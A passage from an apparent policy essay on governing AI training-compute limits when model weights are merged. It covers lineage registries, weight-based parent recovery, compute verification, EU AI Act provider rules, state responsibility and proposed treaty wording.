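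MIRI's draft would require reports on the ancestor and the five branches but not on the average.

Hong and colleagues want regulators to require disclosure of everything a model was built from. They traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 links between models, data sets, websites and tests, some nine steps back. Their map of OLMo 3 has 681 items, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude 4. They attribute the gap to closed developers disclosing less. One developer's map can link to another's instead of repeating it, so the system wouldn't need a central database. A treaty registry could use the same design for a much shorter list of items.

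Horwitz and colleagues think that forcing developers to document their models is doomed to fail. They compare it to documenting software, which everyone recommends and few people do. They are probably right about the millions of fine-tunes made by hobbyists, but too pessimistic about expensive training runs. A registry could start with the few base models from which most models on Hugging Face derive. The developers of those base models track their compute because they pay for it.

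### Rebuilding family trees from the weights

Software can fill some of the gaps by comparing weights. Pairwise tests show whether two models are related, but a family tree must also show which came from which. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) described a way to do this and rebuilt a graph of more than 500 models. Horwitz and colleagues then tried the method on three real families from Hugging Face, where it did much worse. Their own method also uses regularities in how people use the site. For example, the parent's upload date was earlier than the child's in 99.73% of documented pairs. The table gives the share of parents each method identified correctly:

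| Family | 2024 method | Horwitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 33% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 51% | 85% |

If each link in a model's recorded lineage has an 80% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all five links in a five-link chain will be right only about a third of the time. The effect on compute totals is smaller, because mistaking a fine-tuned model's sibling for its parent still leads back to the same ancestor, whose training usually makes up nearly all of the total.

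These figures don't show how well the method finds the parents of a merge, because Horwitz and colleagues took the parents from the model card when the card listed them. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that uses one other family member for comparison and correctly places a merge of two relatives below their shared ancestor about 96% of the time. It doesn't identify which two relatives were merged.

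Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, can identify them if samples of their weights are on file. For each model they store a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, which includes weights taken from fixed positions. If a merged model is a weighted average of its parents, its sample is the same weighted average of their samples, so a regression can recover the shares. Let y be the merged model's sample, x_0 the ancestor's and x_1 to x_n those of the possible parents:

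y − x_0 ≈ β_1 (x_1 − x_0) + … + β_n (x_n − x_0)

The β's are the parents' shares. For one merge made with DARE and TIES, the estimates came within 0.011 of the published recipe.

If the developer in the five-branch example declares only four branches, an inspector who repeats the declared average will get a hash that doesn't match. The regression will give each declared branch a share of 0.20, not the declared 0.25. If the five branches changed the ancestor by similar amounts in unrelated directions, the regression will also leave a fifth of the merged model's change, measured by squared size, unexplained.

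The developer could reply that the difference comes from training after the merge, which would be hard to disprove. Bin Adil and Aamir score how much better a mixture explains a model than its best single parent does. An exact merge scores close to 1 and a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, but an ordinary fine-tune of one parent still scores about 0.25. They report a merge only when the score is above 0.30, which leaves a narrow margin. If the fifth branch was never on file, the regression can show that something is missing, but not what it was or how much compute it took. The regression also can't detect distillation.

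For models whose developers don't release the weights, Ogawa and colleagues compare the probabilities that different models assign to training examples. Fine-tuning raises these probabilities, and later descendants inherit the increase. The method found the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with 13–17% by chance. But it needs every member of the family and a complete list of the training tasks, and it doesn't cover merges.

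### Checking the declared compute

Erben and colleagues suggest several ways for regulators to check a declared total. Most of them would do little to expose a hidden parent.

**Comparing the two standard estimates** of training compute, one from chip use and the other from the model's size and data, catches only a badly misreported total. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than about tenfold as implausible. If the developer in the example presented the merged model as a single branch trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the two estimates would agree, because that training took place.

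Records for a whole facility would reveal more. The four hidden branches would have occupied 1,000 H100s for about 23 days, and an inspector could compare the cloud company's records with the declared runs. The comparison could expose undeclared training, but not what the developer did with the results. It would also miss a parent model that the developer had downloaded or trained with a different cloud company. About three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate.

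**Flagging models that perform too well** for their declared compute could in principle help find undeclared parents. In the example, the true compute total is 3.2 times the declared one. But at the rate of progress MIRI cites, an honest developer could gain the same advantage from about a year of better methods. A merge that wasted some of its parents' training would stand out even less. This check might catch a developer who hid nine tenths of the compute, but probably not the one in the example.

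**Inspecting checkpoints** could expose a hidden parent as well as a false compute total. A treaty could require developers to save a model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of training and check whether it led from one checkpoint to the next. An undeclared merge would appear as a jump that the declared training couldn't reproduce, though this wouldn't identify the hidden parent. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences because large runs are never perfectly repeatable. A hundred checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 14 terabytes, and repeating 1% of one branch would cost about $5,000 at MIRI's price.

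**Whistleblowers** could expose either kind of lie and name the hidden parent. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest secure channels for employees of AI developers and cloud companies. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also relies on whistleblowers and interviews. This should work fairly well in a laboratory where dozens of people know about a large training run, but it won't help with someone who averages downloaded models alone at home.

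### Secrecy

Laboratories won't want to publish their internal lineages because these would show competitors what they tried and how much it cost. Hong and colleagues expect providers to argue that their training data sources are trade secrets, and the same argument could apply to parent models. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying their agreement risks leaking sensitive information.

Confidential filing addresses much of this objection. Under the AI Act, technical documentation already goes to officials on request, not to the public. A registry could keep its records private and publish only each model's hash, total compute and any parents that were already public.

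Developers could also file samples of their weights instead of the full files. At 1.5 megabytes per model, samples for all 3.3 million models on Hugging Face would take about 5 terabytes. To prevent fakes, the registry could choose which weights to sample after the developer had filed the file's hash. If the hash is built from hashes of small blocks, an inspector can confirm that a sample belongs to the file without seeing the rest.

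Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the registry's work, and outsiders have raised some of the best-known doubts about lineage so far. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. A registry could do that in private and publish the conclusion, if people trusted the registry. Trust would be harder to establish between the United States and China, because each would want its own inspectors to see the other's files.

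### A trial with planted lies

A government could test a registry before any treaty relied on it. One team would make about 200 small models with known histories, including fine-tunes, merges with and without later training, and distilled students. The team would file accurate declarations for half of the models, and for the rest it would leave out a parent, understate the compute or claim a false common ancestor. A second team would then try to identify the false declarations, first from the declarations alone, then with fingerprints, and finally with full weights and checkpoints.

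Most of these models would cost very little to train. Fine-tuning a model with 1 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about $6 at MIRI's price. The set should also include several families with long branches like those in the treaty example, which would cost about $2,900 each at a thousandth of the original compute.

The government would measure how many hidden parents the second team found, how many honest declarations it wrongly challenged, and how often its count-once totals were accurate to within the European Commission's 30% margin. A few laboratories could then file real lineages confidentially for a year, while an auditor compared a random sample of the filings with the laboratories' storage and chip records. This would show whether companies' records are complete enough to support their declarations.

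If the second team found hidden parents only when their fingerprints were on file, a treaty would have to require developers to file fingerprints for every model above a certain size, whether or not anyone planned to merge it. If a little training after the merge could hide a parent even when its fingerprint was on file, declarations would not stop a developer determined to cheat, and inspectors would have to rely on measuring compute at the chips.

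## Who answers for a model merged from other people's weights

A complete and accurate lineage record would show that a merged model exceeds a limit, but not who should answer for it. The people who trained the parent models may live in different countries and have broken no rule, and the person who merged them may have done almost no computation.

Suppose a company in state B trains a base model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. It then trains the model with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the new version. A laboratory in state C trains its own copy of the base model with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP and releases that. A developer in state A downloads the two further-trained models, averages their weights and uploads the result to a website that people in the EU can use.

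The company's model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the laboratory's took 7 × 10^24, so neither reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the base model counts once, the merged model comes to 1.1 × 10^25. At a tenth of the scale, the same three actors would produce a model of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP under a treaty limit of 10^24. (The example again ignores MIRI's separate cap on post-training.)

### The one-third test

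Nearly all the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, wherever they live and whether or not they charge for it. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats the person who uploads a model to an online repository as the provider, not the repository's owner. The upload has to be part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist may fall outside the Act.

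The developer in state A seems to fit this definition. But section 3.2 of the guidelines has separate rules for downstream modifiers, people who change a model that someone else provides. The Commission didn't want every small change to create a new provider, so a modifier becomes one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

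The laboratory in state C easily passes this test because it used 2.5 times the base model's compute, so it is the provider of its own model. The developer in state A falls far short, because averaging two models of 70 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, while a third of the company's total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original's compute use a fixed figure instead. For an original below the systemic-risk threshold, that figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which is still far more than averaging takes.

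The Commission seems to have had further training in mind. It says it made the test relative to the original model's compute because modifications typically involve training on more data, which takes more compute in a larger model. But merging can change a model a great deal without any training.

### How a model could end up without a provider

Under paragraph 121 of the same guidelines, the parents' compute counts toward the merged model's total, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. But under the one-third test the developer in state A is not the merged model's provider, and the company and the laboratory are providers only of their own models, so on this reading nobody has those duties.

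Paragraph 70 gives the full systemic-risk duties to a modifier who passes the one-third test, but only if the original model already had systemic-risk status. Neither parent model here did, so the paragraph doesn't fill the gap. Designation by the Commission wouldn't fill it either, because the duties and any fine would still fall on a provider.

The gap closes if the second parent's compute counts as part of the modification. It then makes no difference which parent the Commission treats as the original:

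| Original model | Training the merge brings in | Share of the original's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Company's, 6 × 10^24 | Laboratory's own, 5 × 10^24 | 83% |
| Laboratory's, 7 × 10^24 | Company's later training, 4 × 10^24 | 57% |

The guidelines' wording gives this reading little support. The test concerns compute "used for the modification", and the developer in state A used none of the laboratory's chips. Paragraph 121 also applies only to cumulative compute, whereas the one-third test for an ordinary model seems to use the Commission's narrower measure.

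The Commission's reasons for the test support the reading much better. It expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model significantly and to draw on a large amount of new data. Both are plausible when someone adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of another laboratory's training. If that training were left out, a modifier who becomes a provider would also, oddly, have to write an empty data summary, because the summary covers only the data used for the modification and averaging uses none.

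### Other ways to identify a provider

Legal commentary on modified models has mostly concerned fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, come closest to describing a model that no provider answers for. They imagine an organization that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the EU AI Act bound only original providers, the organization would have no obligations, and neither would the original provider, which had no part in the fine-tuning. They conclude that the Act should be read as treating some of those who modify models as providers. Their list of ways to customize a model ranges from writing prompts to distillation but omits merging.

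Neither the Act nor the guidelines name a responsible party for changes that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets this as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider. For a merge, this would make the company and the laboratory jointly responsible for a model that neither of them made. They might not know about it, since the Act doesn't require modifiers to inform them.

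Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to demand reports, audits and compensation from modifiers. That could work for commercial licenses, but it is much harder for open weights, because restrictive terms could disqualify the provider from the open-source exemptions. However, the Commission allows open licenses to require credit for the original creators, so a license could perhaps require anyone who merges the model to name every parent model.

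Orrick also notes an exception, which is that someone who releases a modified model under their own name or trademark may become its provider. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but think a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid it. A model's address on Hugging Face includes the uploader's account name, and it isn't clear whether that counts as releasing the model under the uploader's own name.

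A better argument is that merging creates a new model, so the one-third test doesn't apply. In paragraph 121, the European Commission describes a model "created by combining model weights", and whoever creates and releases a model is normally its provider. The one-third figure is also only indicative. The underlying standard is a significant change in capabilities, and a merge that brought a model up to the frontier would meet it, however little compute the merge took. But in its FAQ, the Commission treats the figure more like a definition. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third.

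The developer in state A is probably the provider, since nobody else decided to make the model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes newer guidance from the AI Office and mildly supports this reading. It reports that duties may shift with the level of modification and with control over the resulting system. A developer who had read only the FAQ could still reasonably disagree.

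Regulators could avoid the compute question by measuring how differently the modified model behaves from the original. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing the two models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. They leave it to policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a model new. A merged model has at least two originals, and it might behave much like one and very differently from another.

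### Repairing the guidelines

Ordinary fine-tuning can produce the same gap. If a model was trained with compute X and someone modifies it using just under X/3, the new total is just under 4X/3, which can exceed 10^25 whenever X is above 7.5 × 10^24. A modifier could therefore take any model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 past the systemic-risk threshold without meeting the one-third test.

The Commission could fix most of this with two additions. The first would count the training behind any weights brought in from another model as part of the modification, except training that the original model already contains. Without that exception, a hobbyist who averaged two fine-tuned versions of the same 8-billion-weight model would appear to have added 100% of the original's compute, rather than about 0.007%, and would become a provider.

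The other addition would make anyone who modifies a model its provider if the modification takes the model's total training compute past 10^25 FLOP. This rule needs a minimum amount of compute for the modification itself. Otherwise, a student who slightly fine-tuned a model just below the threshold would take on the duties of a frontier laboratory.

### What the three states owe

The AI Act binds companies and individuals directly, whereas a treaty binds states, which must then control what people do in their jurisdiction. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bars governments from permitting activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but its compute limit covers only training runs, and a plain average of models' weights probably isn't one. State A therefore probably wouldn't breach the agreement by allowing the merge. Suppose instead that the treaty counts the parent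 models' training compute toward the merged model's total, and that no party may permit anyone in its jurisdiction to make a model above the limit.

The general law of state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission (ILC) set out in articles in 2001, does not normally treat a private developer's act as an act of the state. State A would therefore answer only for failing to prevent the merge. Many duties of prevention require only due diligence, which means the state must take the reasonable measures available to it. The International Court of Justice applied this standard in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007. It held that a state doesn't breach a duty to prevent genocide merely because genocide takes place, and that what a state must do depends partly on its capacity to influence the people involved.

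No government can monitor every laptop, so State A would probably meet a due-diligence standard if it had banned such merges, required developers to declare them and investigated credible reports. Once another state pointed out the uploaded file, State A would have to get it taken down and enforce its law against the developer, although people might already have copied the model. A treaty could impose a stricter duty, but it is open to argument whether a phrase like "shall not permit" does so.

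States B and C didn't host the merge, so the duty not to permit it doesn't cover them. They could be responsible only for helping state A. Under Article 16 of the ILC's articles, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. According to the ILC's commentary, the helping state must also give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether this means it must intend the breach.

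Article 16 would hardly ever apply to released weights. A company and a laboratory released them, not the governments of B and C, although a government that funded or approved a release would have contributed something. If state A exercised due diligence, it committed no wrongful act for anyone to aid. Article 16 also requires knowledge of the circumstances of a particular breach, and knowing that strangers might someday merge published weights falls far short of that. The result would be different if officials in state C knew that state A's government was planning the merge and paid for the laboratory's training to make it possible.

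Article 16 is even less useful when one of the states hasn't joined the treaty. If state A hasn't joined, the merge doesn't breach any treaty obligation of A's, so B and C cannot be complicit in a breach even though the treaty binds them. If state B hasn't joined, making the model would not be wrongful for B, so the article's last condition is not met.

### Whether the merger or the releasers should be responsible

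Whoever merges the models should arguably be responsible, because only they know which models will be combined and can decide not to combine them, and the releasers' models were lawful on their own. Hacker and Holweg propose a way of tracing harm that would also suit merged models. If a customized model produces harmful output and the base model doesn't under the same test, the customizer is probably at fault. For a merged model, investigators would test both of the original models.

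People who merge models are numerous, often anonymous and seldom able to pay for any harm that results. They may also be unable to find out how much compute went into training the parent models.

Releasers are far fewer than the people downstream of them, and they have the compute records. Hacker and Holweg defend duties for developers of general-purpose models on the principle that the law should burden whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. One developer can act at the source so that a thousand others don't have to. Release is also the last point at which anyone controls the weights.

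A releaser can't know which other models someone will add. A treaty would have to forbid releasing any model above 5 × 10^23 FLOP to guarantee that no merge of two unrelated models exceeded 10^24. For merges of ten, the ceiling would be 10^23. Making releasers answer for every possible merge would therefore mean a much lower compute limit for open-weight models. Releasers also can't easily predict the effects of a modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that bounds how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

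Older parents and parents from non-party states expose different weaknesses:

| Who has the duty | Parent released before the agreement | Parent released by a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Covers the new merge, but the treaty must say whether old compute counts | Covers the merge if it happens in a party state, but the parent's compute may be unknown |
| Releaser | No effect on weights already public | No effect, because the treaty doesn't bind the non-party |
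| Both | Only the merger's duty applies to this parent | Only the merger's duty applies to this parent |

Shared responsibility works best if whoever merges the models answers for the merged model, and those who released the original weights have to supply the information the merging party needs. A releaser should answer for filing a false compute figure or helping to plan an unlawful merge, but one who filed an accurate record should not be responsible for what strangers later do with the weights.

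### Treaty wording that would close the gaps

A treaty would need provisions along these lines:

1. Combining the weights of trained models makes a new model, however little compute it takes. Whoever combines them, or has them combined, is its developer.
2. The new model's compute includes every distinct training run behind its parents since the agreement began, wherever the run took place.
3. Each party must prohibit anyone within its jurisdiction from making, hosting or running a model above the limit, and must take all reasonable measures to enforce this. It must act within a fixed time after another party or the treaty body reports such a model.
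4. Anyone who releases weights above a reporting level must file their hash, their ancestor and the compute used. If a parent has no record, the merger must use the treaty body's estimate.
5. No party may help anyone, including people in non-party states, to make a model above the limit once it knows of the plan or has received notice of it.

The fifth provision has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties promise never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. The word "anyone" avoids two limits of Article 16, because it covers private people and doesn't require another state to have broken the law. Requiring knowledge or notice protects states whose companies merely publish weights.

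In the treaty-scale version of the example, all three states are parties and all the training is new, so the merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer in state A has broken the limit, and state A must act as soon as it receives notice. The company and the laboratory have done nothing wrong if they filed accurate records.

If the company had released both its models before the agreement, only the laboratory's 5 × 10^23 would count, and the merge would be lawful even though the merged model would contain the same training. A treaty that leaves existing models in use must either allow this or forbid people from combining models they are already allowed to run.

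If the laboratory is in a non-party state, its 5 × 10^23 FLOP still counts toward the total. The treaty places no duty on the laboratory and only sets how the developer in state A calculates that total. The treaty body might have to estimate the laboratory's figure from the model's size and any published information about its data, and the estimate could be very rough if the laboratory is secretive.

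The wording is least effective when state A is outside the treaty. States B and C could refuse to help with a plan they knew about, but they couldn't withdraw weights that were already public. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to draw in nearly every other country by offering benefits such as access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing economic sanctions. Their draft also allows the coalition to disrupt the development of superintelligence in countries that stay out. Such measures might stop a large training project, but they are poorly suited to stopping one person from merging two downloaded models.
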